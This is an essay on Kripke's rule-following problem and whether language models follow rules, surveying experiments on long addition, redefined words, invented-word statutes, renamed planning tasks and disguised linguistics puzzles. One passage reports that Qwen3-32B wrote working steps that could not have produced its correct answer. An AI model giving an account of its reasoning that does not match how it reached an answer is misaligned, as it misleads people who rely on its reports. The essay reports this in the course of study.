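In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke concedes that no fact about the individual answers the sceptic. He asks instead when people are entitled to say that someone means addition, and why they find it useful to say so. A customer hands a grocer a slip that reads "five red apples". The grocer recites the numerals up to five and hands over an apple at each one. The customer can say that the grocer means five by "five" because the grocer's responses agree with everyone else's in enough cases, and because his occasional mistakes are not bizarre, as answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be. Kripke argues that for someone who has lived alone on an island since birth, whatever seems right is right, so we cannot distinguish between that person following a rule and only thinking they are.

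Blackburn replies that communities face the same problem. Their dispositions are also finite, so a whole community may be adding, or may be following a deviant function that differs from addition only for numbers none of its members can reach. On the community view, whatever seems right to all of them would also be right. And someone alone on an island can compare what he does today with the marks he made last year. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker agree that a practice requires regular action over time but not several people. Boghossian raises a deeper difficulty. If there are no facts about which rule anyone is following, it is hard to see how there can be facts about whether speakers comply with the community's conditions for saying that someone means addition. The community solution accounts well for how people discover and correct mistakes, but less well for what makes them mistakes.

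### Why some rule-following must be blind

Suppose these replies succeed and the sceptic has an answer. Boghossian argues that rule-following would still be puzzling. Take his rule of answering every email on receipt. To act on it, he has to think "this is an email I have just received" and conclude that he should answer it. That step is an inference, and to infer is itself to follow a rule, roughly "from 'if C, do A' and C, conclude 'do A'". If following the second rule also takes an inference, it requires a third, and he will never answer the email. He presents the problem as five claims that cannot all be true:

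1. It is possible to follow a rule.
2. Following a rule consists in acting on one's acceptance of it.
3. Accepting a rule consists in a mental state with a general content, such as an intention.
4. Acting on such a state in a particular case takes an inference.
5. To infer is to follow a rule.

Boghossian finds the third claim the most plausible to reject. On this view, people in the most basic cases do not act on a representation of what the rule requires, which is how he understands Wittgenstein's remark about obeying a rule "blindly". But the only available account of blind acceptance seems to be dispositional, and it faces all the problems Kripke raised. Attributing the process to the brain instead of the person does not help. If the brain represents the rule, it needs an inference to apply it, and if it does not, the account is dispositional again. Boghossian ends by suggesting that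 we might have to treat the application of a rule as basic and reject the fourth claim, though he is not sure this makes sense.

Wright's *Rule-Following Without Reasons* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. We can often explain what someone did by citing a rule and the circumstances that called for it, but only if the person can recognise those circumstances without using the rule. Someone who followed the rule "call red things 'red'" in this way would have to judge that a thing is red before she could apply the word. She would therefore need the concept before she had any language, a picture of language learning that Wittgenstein attacked. Wright concludes that in the basic cases nothing really guides us.

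Alexander Miller thinks both arguments wrongly assume a step between a rule and its application. A person trained in a custom can apply a rule directly, as a fluent reader recognises a word without consulting the alphabet. This is plausible as a description, but Miller does not think "training" and "custom" can be explained without already using the notion of meaning. His account therefore does not distinguish training that produces a rule-follower from training that produces only a habit.

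The regress helps the classical computational view in one respect. If people also reach a point where they simply act, the lack of insight in a machine's lowest-level steps is not enough to show that it isn't following rules. Haugeland's chess computer ends the regress this way, with parts that move tokens without any further rules to guide them. But Kripke's argument about machines applies to those parts. Their behaviour fits more than one function, and the shapes of the tokens do not settle which function determines what counts as a mistake.

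The argument also weakens the grounded view. Searle says that the content of "Drive on the left" guides the driver. If this means that the driver consults the content and works out what it requires, the regress begins, so at some point he must keep left without working anything out. A connection to the world does not fix the extension of a word either. Someone who has learned to recognise horses from a few hundred examples has dispositions that also fit a category containing all those horses and, from next year, some cows. Harnad could reply that the world corrects such errors, as it does when his castaway eats the wrong mushroom. But a stomach ache is evidence only that this mushroom was toxic. It is evidence that she misused a word only if she already meant "edible" by it.

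### Whether a language model can be part of the practice

In *Asymmetric Communication* (July 2026), Fenoglio uses Wittgenstein and Kripke to argue that language models do not follow rules. A machine can produce outputs that match the pattern of addition, but Fenoglio holds that following the rule also requires taking part in a practice where others can evaluate and correct what one does and ask for a justification. Fenoglio draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making an assertion means taking on a commitment that others can challenge. A speaker who is challenged has to defend or withdraw the claim, and may lose standing if it was unfounded. Fenoglio argues that only the human in a conversation with a model takes on such commitments and answers for them.

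Fenoglio calls this criterion positional rather than behavioural. It concerns a model's standing, not its abilities, so neither a test score nor the model's accurate reports about its own internal states could satisfy it. Fenoglio leaves open whether artificial systems might acquire that standing in future institutions.

The argument goes further than Kripke's solution. For Kripke, whether we can say that the grocer means five by "five" depends on whether the grocer's responses agree with ours and whether his mistakes are intelligible. A model that handles sums or refunds as well as the grocer meets these conditions to the same degree. Blackburn's objection also applies. If no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as correct, we need to know how adding participants could do so.

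People do correct models. Human ratings during training change what a model does later, and a customer who tells a chatbot that it has miscounted the days may get an apology, a new count and a quotation from the policy. Fenoglio would answer that these are only causal effects, because the model is not accountable for its verdict and loses nothing if it is wrong. That is a good reason to hold the shop responsible rather than the chatbot, but a weaker reason to deny that the chatbot follows the policy. Boghossian's calculator follows the rule for addition, at least in his sub-personal sense, without having a standing in any practice.

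### Addition and abstraction as Kripkean tests

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) treat a model's training data as the finite history in Kripke's puzzle. They argue that a good score on held-out examples only adds a few more cases to that history. They therefore keep a rule fixed and extend the range of cases to which a model must apply it.

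In their first experiment, they trained existing language models further on 50,000 addition problems with numbers of up to n digits, and then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. These are some of the results:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
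| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with digit positions marked | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The last row is for a version of the model that received an explicit signal for each digit's column. The signal contained no information about carrying or how to add a column.

In another experiment, the prompt contained a rule for addition. Models had to add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, write down the resulting digit, remove the last digits and repeat until no digits were left, recording each step. With 100 problems at each length, Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of five-digit sums right and 39 per cent of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 per cent to zero.

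The recorded steps were often worse than the answers. Qwen3-32B removed the digits correctly almost every time, but it got the carry right in only 49.4 per cent of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same value. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote a zero at every step, ended with a record that gives 100000, and then correctly answered 96460. Across all lengths, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its final step. The paper's main text reports 24 entirely correct records among the 90 correct five-digit sums, but its appendix reports none.

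The test of abstraction used 214 pairs of word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The prompt labels these numbers a, b, c and d, and the model has to find the formula (a − b − c)d. It then has to apply its formula to the second problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 53 and 89 of them for other purposes, and sells the rest for 17 dollars each. The correct answer is 3,485 dollars.

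Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B were almost equally accurate when they solved the second problem directly, at 91.6 and 90.2 per cent. When they had to find and apply a formula, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 per cent. Barman and colleagues then changed the second problems so that the largest number in each had 13 digits. Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5 per cent, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent, although Llama still found more than 85 per cent of the formulas.

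Barman and colleagues conclude that models have not fully learned to use abstraction or recursion. In their control for abstraction, Qwen3-32B had to solve the 13-digit problems directly, without any formula, and got only 36.4 per cent right. Much of its difficulty was therefore with calculating on long numbers, which is a simpler explanation than a failure to use abstraction. A person who knows that the area of a field is its length times its width may also multiply two 13-digit numbers wrongly.

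### A different rule or a limited ability?

Barman and colleagues expect someone who has learned the rule for addition to get worse gradually, not suddenly, as the numbers get longer, because memory or attention is limited. A model that gets 90 per cent of five-digit sums right and slips at the same rate on every digit would decline gradually, to roughly 48 per cent on 35-digit sums (0.9 to the seventh power). Qwen3-32B got 39 per cent, which is not far below that. The same calculation gives about 25 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, which got none right. A steady rate of slips also cannot explain why Lucie-7B was almost perfect up to 30 digits and usually wrong at 31 or 32.

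Lucie's sudden failure resembles quus because it begins where the examples end. But a person who means quus has a definite answer for large numbers and gives it consistently. To show that a model had learned a quus-like rule, researchers would have to find another function that fits its wrong answers, and they cannot find one from a score that counts only correct sums.

The results with marked digit positions suggest that the models struggle partly because they have trouble lining up columns in sums of unfamiliar length. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer sums test both representing long numbers and adding them. People also lose their place in long columns, but usually not as soon as a sum is one digit longer than any they did at school. The study has no figures for people, who would normally work on paper and check their answers. The researchers tested open models with at most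 70 billion parameters, and switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning in the tests with supplied rules and word problems. The scores are therefore weak evidence about larger models that can reason at length or use a calculator.

Better scores could not refute Kripke's sceptic either. A model that adds 35-digit numbers perfectly may be computing a function that differs from addition at 36 digits. We can call its answers there mistakes only if we have already decided that addition is the standard, and the same is true when we mark a child's homework. A teacher who sees a child answer 28 to 19 + 19 can still test whether the child forgets to carry by giving her other sums.

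Qwen3-32B answered 55900 + 40560 correctly, but the steps it wrote down lead to 100000, so it cannot have reached its answer by carrying them out as written. It acted in accord with the rule for addition but did not follow the procedure in the prompt. Similarly, if a pupil does a sum in her head and then makes up the working, her teacher can tell that she did not use the method on the board, but cannot conclude that she is unable to add.

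## Where the views part, and what an experiment can show

Suppose a shop gives its refund desk the rule "Refuse refunds above $500 unless a supervisor has approved." A customer asks for $700, no supervisor has approved the request, and the desk doesn't pay. Searle, Harnad, Fodor and Kripke could all agree that the decision was correct and still disagree about whether the desk had followed the rule. Experiments can settle part of that disagreement, but part of it would remain even if we knew everything about how the desk reached its decision.

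### Four disagreements

One dispute is about what must cause the refusal. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) argues that a system follows a rule only if a representation of the rule affects what it does, and that a built-in procedure is not enough. An experimenter can look for such an effect by changing the text of the rule or altering a model's internal activity. Searle also requires the content of the rule to help cause the behaviour. Experiments of this kind cannot test that, because the only way to tell a reader that a rule's content has changed is to change some marks on a page or screen. If the verdict then changes, the new marks explain it as well as the new content does.

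Harnad and the formalists disagree about whether the responder itself must connect the words "refund" and "supervisor" to actual refunds and supervisors. Researchers could put a camera at the desk and find out whether a machine recognises the supervisor or notices that a customer has forged her signature. A text-only test can't show this, because it provides the facts in words. Even if the machine passed, philosophers could still disagree about whether "supervisor" needs this ability to have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière, for example, think a system can refer to things without it.

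It is easier to test whether a system responds to the structure of a rule. Hahn and Chater distinguish applying a rule from comparing a new case with remembered ones. A request either satisfies the rule's condition or doesn't, while similarity is a matter of degree. A refund of $501 is much more like one of $499 than one of $5,000, but a rule with a $500 threshold groups it with the $5,000 refund. A sharp change in verdicts at $500 is evidence that the system is applying the rule. It isn't proof, because one could define two requests as "similar" exactly when the rule gives the same verdict on both, and comparing cases would then reproduce every verdict. Even if all the evidence pointed to structure-sensitive processing, Searle and Harnad would still deny that such processing is enough.

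Experiments can do least to settle the last disagreement, which is about whether a system on its own can be right or wrong at all. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) explains rule-following as a by-product of acting jointly, teaching and learning. People may have come to follow rules this way, but that wouldn't show that it is the only way. Researchers can test whether a model changes its verdicts after a correction, but calling it a correction already assumes the standard whose source is in dispute.

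### One rule in four versions

Any action conforms to countless rules, so a single verdict is very little evidence of which rule produced it. If the desk turns down the $700 request while it is raining, its refusal also conforms to "Refuse refunds when it rains." Experimenters therefore change the rule and check whether the verdicts change as the new rule requires.

Assume that the shop pays any refund the rule doesn't block. The refund rule can then vary in four ways:

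- **Paraphrase.** "Turn down requests for more than $500 back, except where a supervisor has agreed." The desk should still not pay the $700.
- **Invented words.** "Blick torvs above $500 unless a mev has daxed." A glossary explains that to blick is to turn down, a torv is a return of money to a customer, a mev is someone in charge of other staff, and to dax is to give permission. The correct verdict is again the same.
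- **Traded meanings.** The original sentence stays, but a note explains that "refuse" now means approve and "approve" means refuse. The desk must therefore approve refunds above $500 unless a supervisor has refused them, so it should pay the $700.
- **A new limit.** The rule has $50 in place of $500. This makes no difference to the $700 request, but the desk should no longer pay a $200 refund that no supervisor has seen.

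The experimenter has to use a request that the supervisor hasn't dealt with, because only such a request shows which meanings the responder is using. If she has already allowed the $700 refund, the desk should pay it under both the original rule and the version with traded meanings. If she has turned it down, the desk presumably shouldn't pay it under either.

The form of the answer matters too. If the new meanings also apply to the reply, the correct answer to the $700 request is "refuse", because that word now means approve. A responder that had ignored the note would give the same answer, so it is safer to ask whether the money should leave the till. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) acknowledge a related problem in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*. They told a model how to interpret a word but measured which word it produced, and how a model interprets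 a word can differ from how it uses the word.

### Three imagined responders

Three hypothetical responders are at the desk. The executor has formal rules for parsing English, substituting definitions and comparing numbers, and applies them to whatever text it receives. The habitual responder recognises the kind of policy and does what such policies usually require, paying refunds of a few hundred dollars and holding larger ones until a supervisor approves. The clerk understands the rule and its purpose, which is to have a second person check before a large sum leaves the shop. No supervisor has seen any of the requests in the table.

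| Version of the rule | Request | Executor | Habitual responder | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $700 | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Paraphrase | $700 | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Invented words | $700 | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay if it recognises the topic; otherwise guesses | Doesn't pay |
| Traded meanings | $700 | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Limit of $50 | $200 | Doesn't pay | Pays | Doesn't pay |
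| Original, open case | Two requests for $300 each, for one $600 purchase | Pays both, unless another rule tells it to add them up | Does whatever shops usually do | Asks a supervisor |

The paraphrase would expose a system that had only memorised the original sentence, but it doesn't separate the three views. The invented words are a weaker test than they seem, because a "return of money to a customer" is obviously a refund. A glossary could hide the topic by defining a torv as "an entry of type 7", but then the clerk, too, would have to apply the rule without knowing what it was about. The traded meanings and the new limit are better tests of habit, because they make the usual verdict wrong.

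In all these versions, the executor and the clerk give the same verdicts. They first differ over the two $300 requests, because the rule's wording doesn't settle whether the limit applies to each request or to the whole purchase. The clerk sees that splitting a refund in two would defeat the purpose of the check. This is only weak evidence of understanding, because someone could give the executor a rule for adding up requests, and the habitual responder may know that shops usually add them up. A case nobody has prepared for is better evidence, though it would not persuade Searle, since a richer rule book could always produce the clerk's verdict.

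### What success and failure show

A model that applies the rule correctly in invented words has shown formal competence, because it has used the definitions and tracked how "unless" connects the two conditions. This doesn't show that any of its words are grounded, since the executor would do just as well without ever having dealt with a customer or money.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, draw a stronger-sounding conclusion from a similar test. They described invented languages to models without giving example outputs, and designed the tasks so that familiar text patterns would be unlikely to produce correct answers. They interpret the models' partial success as evidence of "meaning-mediated abstraction", a term they use in a functional sense, without claiming human-like understanding. Their result is a good argument against the view that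 models only reproduce superficial patterns. But the executor doesn't rely on such patterns either, so the result can't show whether the models have grounded meaning or only formal competence.

People often misread the opposite result too. If a model keeps giving "refuse" its usual meaning after a note has redefined the word, that is poor evidence that the model merely manipulates symbols. A system that applied explicit rules to symbols would substitute the new definition for the old one. The failure shows that the word's ordinary associations prevailed on that occasion over both formal execution and any grasp of the rule. It is also poor evidence that the model had learned nothing about what "refuse" means, because its behaviour reflected the usual meaning too strongly.

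The word "semantics" can confuse this debate because computer scientists and Searle use it differently. In computer science, the semantics of a programming language can be a set of rules for how each step changes the values a program stores. A machine can apply these rules by the shape of the symbols alone, so Searle would count that as syntax. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models programs with changed rules, such as "+" meaning subtract. Most of the models did badly, but they were failing at formal execution, which Searle readily accepts that computers can do.

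### Other reasons for a wrong verdict

A responder may also fail when the meanings are traded because the task is harder: it has to read a note, make two substitutions and work out a reversed rule. The original rule is therefore a poor comparison. A better one would be "Blick refunds above $500 unless a supervisor has daxed", where "blick" means approve and "dax" means refuse. This rule has the same content, number of definitions and correct verdicts as the version with traded meanings, but no familiar meanings to resist. If a model does well with "blick" and "dax" but badly with "refuse" and "approve", these extra steps alone don't explain the gap.

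Wang (2026) used this kind of control in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*. In one example, the prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a related word. The new definition favours "forest", while the ordinary meaning favours "hospital". In the control, a word with weak associations, such as "class", replaces "doctor", and the two possible answers stay the same. Wang measures the model's preference for the right answer t over the familiar one d as

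S = log P(t) − log P(d),

and the interference as

Δ = (average S with neutral words) − (S with the familiar word).

If Δ is positive, the familiar word has weakened the model's preference for the right answer. Δ was positive on average in each of the 11 small open models that Wang tested. Counting only wrong verdicts would miss cases where the preference weakened but the model still answered correctly.

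Invented words bring a different problem, because the software may split "blick" into several tokens while "refuse" is only one. Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced programming symbols with characters from the Caucasian-Albanian script, which lengthened the median program in their simplest set from 81 tokens to 142. They repeated the test with unfamiliar symbols that each took up a single token, though only on GPT-4o-mini, and the scores stayed about as low. Unusual strings can also turn up in an answer just because they were in the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues controlled for this by showing models the same rare letter pairs in two conditions. In one, the model had to write in a new language built from the pairs, and in the other it had to write an ordinary English story, for which the pairs were irrelevant.

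The glossary also adds four definitions to remember. To measure that burden, an experimenter could attach to the original rule an equally long glossary that leaves its meaning unchanged, for instance by defining "refuse" as "turn down". She could also ask what "dax" means before asking for a verdict. Thimmaiah and colleagues similarly tested whether models could match each formal rule to an English description, and most did so almost perfectly. They also tested choosing the rules for a single statement separately from tracing a whole program as its values changed. A model that manages only the first task may be able to apply each rule but lose track of the results.

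The hardest confound to remove is doubt about whether the writer means the instruction. A sensible clerk might take "$50" for a typing error, or suspect that a note swapping "refuse" and "approve" is a joke. She would give the same verdict as someone responding from habit, but for a better reason. Goworek and Dubossarsky point out that people often reinterpret instructions in light of what comes next. Someone who has heard "Put the kettle on" may change her plans on hearing "Do we have some orange juice left?" In the model they tested, one later sentence using a redefined word in its ordinary sense could undo the redefinition.

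Wang objects to treating a definition as uncertain evidence, because a definition sets how to read a word within a certain scope. This is true of a definition in force, but the reader still has to judge whether the writer meant it and whether it still applies. An experimenter can reduce the doubt by stating that the change is deliberate and how far it extends, and by keeping "refuse" and "approve" out of the description of the request. Letting the responder ask a question also helps. If the only options are to pay or not, a clerk who suspects a typing error looks just like a responder who never noticed the new limit. If questions are allowed, only the clerk would ask whether the shop meant $500.

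## Rules written in invented words

When a model applies a real law correctly, it may have read the text in its prompt or remembered the law from training. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) faced this ambiguity in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, which tested GPT-3 on the US tax code. With the relevant section in the prompt, GPT-3 answered at best 71 of 100 questions correctly. Without it, GPT-3 recited the law from memory and sometimes got it wrong, for instance by citing a provision about children as if it were about brothers and sisters. The researchers therefore wrote statutes about things that don't exist, so that GPT-3 couldn't rely on memory of the law.

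### Statutes about rolangs

One of these statutes has three parts:

- Section 1001(a): "rolang" means any soultratessly or any parkinse.
- Section 1001(b): "soultratessly" means any oxideney or any chastiles.
- Section 1001(c): "parkinse" means any portle or any frestes.

GPT-3 was then told that Alexis is a portle and asked whether section 1001(b) applies to her. It doesn't, because a portle is a kind of parkinse, and section 1001(c) covers those. GPT-3 restated all three definitions correctly but concluded that section 1001(b) applied.

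Blair-Stanek and colleagues varied the number of alternatives in each definition and the number of layers of definitions. The statute about rolangs has two alternatives per definition and two layers. They asked every question twice, once with no examples and once after two worked examples about the same statute. The correct answer was "no" half the time, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

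| Alternatives per definition | Layers of definitions | Correct without examples | Correct with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 78% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 70% | 98% |
| 4 | 2 | 69% | 97% |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | 87% |
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 81% |

The invented words don't seem to have been the main difficulty. The two examples contained no new information about rolangs, but they showed GPT-3 how to state what the section covers and then check whether the person's category is on the list. Adding them removed every error on the simplest statutes. Without examples, GPT-3 made 2,272 errors in 9,000 trials with invented words, and in 2,204 of them it said that a provision applied when it didn't. Everyone in the questions was a rolang in one way or another, so GPT-3 may have been answering whether the statute as a whole covered Alexis. The effect of the English wording fits this explanation, since accuracy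 fell to 52 per cent when the question was whether Alexis was a rolang "as per" section 1001(b).

The deeper statutes caused a different problem, and the examples didn't solve it. Asked about section 1001(c)(2) of one statute, GPT-3 quoted the definition in section 1001(b)(2) and applied that instead. It failed to keep track of the statute's structure, which an ordinary computer program wouldn't do. When the tax questions were translated into Prolog, a programming language for logic, a computer answered all of them correctly.

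### Planning with renamed actions

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3, and their results on a planning test called Mystery Blocksworld show part of that improvement. In the original Blocksworld, a robot arm has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time, and it can't pick up a block that has another on top. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but changes the names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", for example, and putting one block on another becomes "overcome".

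Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested models on 600 original problems and 600 renamed ones. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6 per cent of the originals, but no ordinary model solved even 5 per cent of the renamed problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers, solved 97.8 per cent of the originals and 52.8 per cent of the renamed ones. A conventional planning program solves both equally well because it does not use the meanings of the names.

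The misleading associations of words like "attack" don't fully explain the drop, because o1-preview did even worse, at 37.3 per cent, when random strings of letters replaced the names. The familiar names in the original problems must therefore have been helping it, probably because text about picking up and stacking blocks is common and contains many hints about what to do next. These scores are from 2024, and o1-preview is now several generations old, but they still help to show how quickly a failure that looked fundamental can shrink.

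### Olympiad puzzles in disguised spelling

The UK Linguistics Olympiad sets school pupils puzzles about languages they don't know. A puzzle gives some words or sentences with English translations, and the pupil has to work out the grammar and translate new ones. A language model may already know the language and so not need to work out the grammar. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by changing the spelling of 82 puzzles.

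Disguising a puzzle by swapping letters at random could destroy the pattern a solver has to find. In Turkish, for example, the suffix for "without" changes to match the last vowel before it. It is "-siz" after e or i and "-suz" after o or u, so "homeless" is "evsiz" and "without salt" is "tuzsuz". If the disguise exchanges e with o and i with u, the two words become "ovsuz" and "tizsiz", and a solver can still discover that the suffix matches the vowel before it. If the disguise exchanged only e and o, "evsiz" would become "ovsiz" and the pattern would break. To prevent this, specialists wrote separate rules for each puzzle, and two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample. With up to six disguises per puzzle, the test has 6,995 questions, and an answer counts only if it is exactly right.

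The best models scored about 0.59 out of 1 on the original puzzles. GPT-5, which has since had several successors, had the highest score on the disguised ones, 0.48. Extended reasoning raised scores substantially. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on the disguised puzzles with it and 0.30 without it, and o3-mini scored 0.31 on its high reasoning setting and 0.13 on its low one. GPT-5 scored 0.81 on the easiest level and at most 0.31 on the hardest.

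Unfamiliar spelling also makes puzzles harder for people. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people either the original or a disguised version of one of six fairly easy puzzles, and those given the disguised version scored 5.7 percentage points lower. On the same six puzzles, reasoning models lost about as much, 5.8 points, while the average for all models fell from 0.45 to 0.37. Not all of the drop from 0.59 to 0.48 should therefore be taken as a sign that models weren't reasoning about the originals.

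Some of the models' success on the original puzzles, however, comes from knowing the language. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8 per cent of the original questions correctly, compared with 2 per cent of the disguised ones. It could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without that information. Disguising the puzzles also lowered scores most for widely spoken languages, such as Japanese and Italian. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation, because disguise lowered scores by a similar amount on five puzzles from 2025 that nobody had yet published online.

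A model that has found a rule should be able to apply it in any spelling. To test this, Khouja and colleagues scored each model only on its worst result across the different spellings of each question, and GPT-5's score fell from 0.48 to 0.29. It had often solved a question in one spelling and failed in another, although the solution was the same. This is the study's strongest evidence that the models' grasp of these rules was unreliable. On a few puzzles, though, some respellings raised the scores.

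Unlike the statutes, the puzzles don't state the rule, so a model may answer wrongly because it never found the rule or because it misapplied it. In one puzzle about Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, "kahma" means "iguana" and "your iguana", said to several people, is "kahmanama", with the ending "-mana-" placed inside the word. Claude Opus 4.1 answered "kahmana", which has the wrong form of the ending in the wrong place, but the answer alone doesn't show where its reasoning went wrong. When Khouja and colleagues supplied the solution steps for two puzzles, the average score of four models on the disguised versions rose from 0.66 to 0.76. Failure to find the rule therefore seems to explain some of the errors, though two puzzles are too few to estimate how many.

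### When invented symbols help

If familiar words can help a model by suggesting the right answer, they should also be able to hurt it by suggesting the wrong one. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), reports a test in which an early version of ChatGPT sometimes did better with invented symbols than with English ones.

The test describes ten boxes and ten keys. At each step someone opens a box and takes a key, and at the end the model has to list the state of all twenty objects. In the English version, the model writes statements such as "OPENED(BOX-4)=True". In the invented version, random strings replace the names, so a statement might read "NvSWxzvJb(jqC-2)=True", and the instructions define each string. Some tests also reverse the usual convention, so that "True" means a box has *not* been opened. An answer counts as correct only if every state is right. The columns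 below show how many example steps, with correct answers, the prompt included.

| Instructions | Symbols | 2 examples | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | English | 22% | 34% | 36% |
| Normal | Invented | 19% | 22% | 52% |
| Reversed, first version | English | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| Reversed, first version | Invented | 13% | 20% | 12% |
| Reversed, second version | English | 6% | 2% | 2% |
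| Reversed, second version | Invented | 19% | 14% | 12% |

ChatGPT did better with the invented symbols in seven of the nine comparisons, including all six with reversed instructions. Yang suggests that the symbols may have freed the model from unhelpful associations and made it rely more on the instructions. That is plausible for the reversed instructions, because a model trained on a lot of code associates "OPENED(BOX-4)=True" with an open box and has no such association for "NvSWxzvJb". It doesn't explain why the model also did better with invented symbols when given normal instructions and five examples. With 50 trials per setting, some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. ChatGPT also did badly throughout, mostly because it failed to keep track of boxes and keys that nobody had touched.

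The Blocksworld and box results suggest that the effect of an invented word depends on the word it replaces. Replacing "pick up" made planning harder for o1-preview because the phrase had provided useful hints. The older ChatGPT did better without "OPENED" when the instructions were reversed, since the word had misled it. Because a fall in scores after renaming also depends on how much the original names helped, it doesn't directly measure how badly a model follows rules.

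### Languages described without examples

A model given a worked example may copy its form. Zimmerman and colleagues avoided this by describing their invented languages without giving worked examples. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3, and Qwen3, running Qwen3 both with and without extended reasoning. Their Llama-3 was a base model, trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions. Each of the five configurations produced 50 outputs per rule, from prompts with slightly different wordings.

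Zimmerman and colleagues challenged a strong version of the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. In this version, surface patterns, such as which words and symbols usually occur together, explain everything a model writes. A correct answer that such patterns made very unlikely would show that this version is false. They also searched eight large collections of training text for distinctive parts of their prompts and answers and found no sign that the models had seen the tasks before.

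**Stories in rare letter pairs.** The first language builds its words from a list of letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "vf" and "px". When GPT-4o had to write a story in the language, 57 per cent of the letter pairs in its typical output were on the list. In the control, where it saw the same list but had to write in English, the figure was 0.2 per cent. OLMo and Qwen with reasoning showed the same contrast. Llama barely used the rare pairs in either case, and its results for the two prompts did not reliably differ.

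This is good evidence that the models didn't repeat unusual letters simply because they had just seen them. It is weaker evidence that they can write a story by rule, because a random generator of rare letter pairs would also pass the test, and the language has no dictionary, so nobody can check whether its sentences mean anything.

In the second task, the models had to write English stories with an irrelevant second verb, marked with the ending "-qw", beside each main verb. One version of the instructions asked only for an irrelevant verb, and the other added that it should be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. Zimmerman and colleagues measured how close the two verbs were on a scale where 1 means almost the same use. The typical figure was about 0.9 for the first version and between roughly 0.2 and 0.3 for the second, depending on the model. The verbs were less similar under the second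 version in all five configurations, including Llama. This result is more informative than the stories because the instruction specifies a relation between meanings but not which verbs to use.

However, the models often got the details wrong. GPT-4o wrote that a king "lovedqw sleep his daughter", putting the ending on the main verb instead of the extra one. Llama and Qwen without reasoning both produced "togetherqw", although "together" isn't a verb. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly when the verbs had to be unrelated. These errors suggest that a model picked up part of the rule and applied it too widely or in the wrong place.

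**Translation.** The third task has a fixed answer. One prompt describes two fictional languages, A and B, and gives this sentence in A:

*Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw.*

It means that Mary spoke to her mother. To translate it into B, the model has to do three things. It moves the verb to the middle, because B has the word order of English. It replaces "Mary's mother" with "she-before-Mary", which is "pxmqiMary", because B describes ancestors as earlier versions of a person. It also changes the ending of the verb from "-qw" to "-jx", since "-qw" marks the past in A but the future in B. The result is:

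*Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary.*

A model that copied the verb unchanged would be saying that Mary will speak to her mother.

Another prompt describes a language of digits and punctuation, in which "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes "354075608095!". The zeros are spaces. "354" is a pronoun marked as female and possessive, "756" is "mother's" and "8" is "cat". In "95!", the 9 is the verb "to be", the 5 puts it in the past, and the exclamation mark shows a positive emotion. The 5 means "female" in one place and "past" in another, so the model can't translate the sentence symbol by symbol.

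In the first translation, all the configurations came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. This test is easy to pass, because a model that just repeated the sentence in A would also share many letters with the answer. The exact translations that some models produced are much better evidence. The models differed more on the language of digits. On a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct answer, Qwen with reasoning typically scored 0.65 and occasionally gave the exact answer, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

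Some failures had little to do with the rules. Llama sometimes repeated the instructions over and over, or produced what looked like the acknowledgements of a research paper. Qwen with reasoning sometimes hit its 4,096-token limit before reaching an answer, so its scores may understate its ability.

### Which parrot the results refute

Zimmerman and colleagues rightly claim to have refuted only the strong version of the stochastic parrot hypothesis. A model that relied on which symbols usually occur together would probably not write "354075608095!", because that string is not a likely continuation of anything in its training text. One model correctly producing such a string is enough to refute the strong version, even if others fail.

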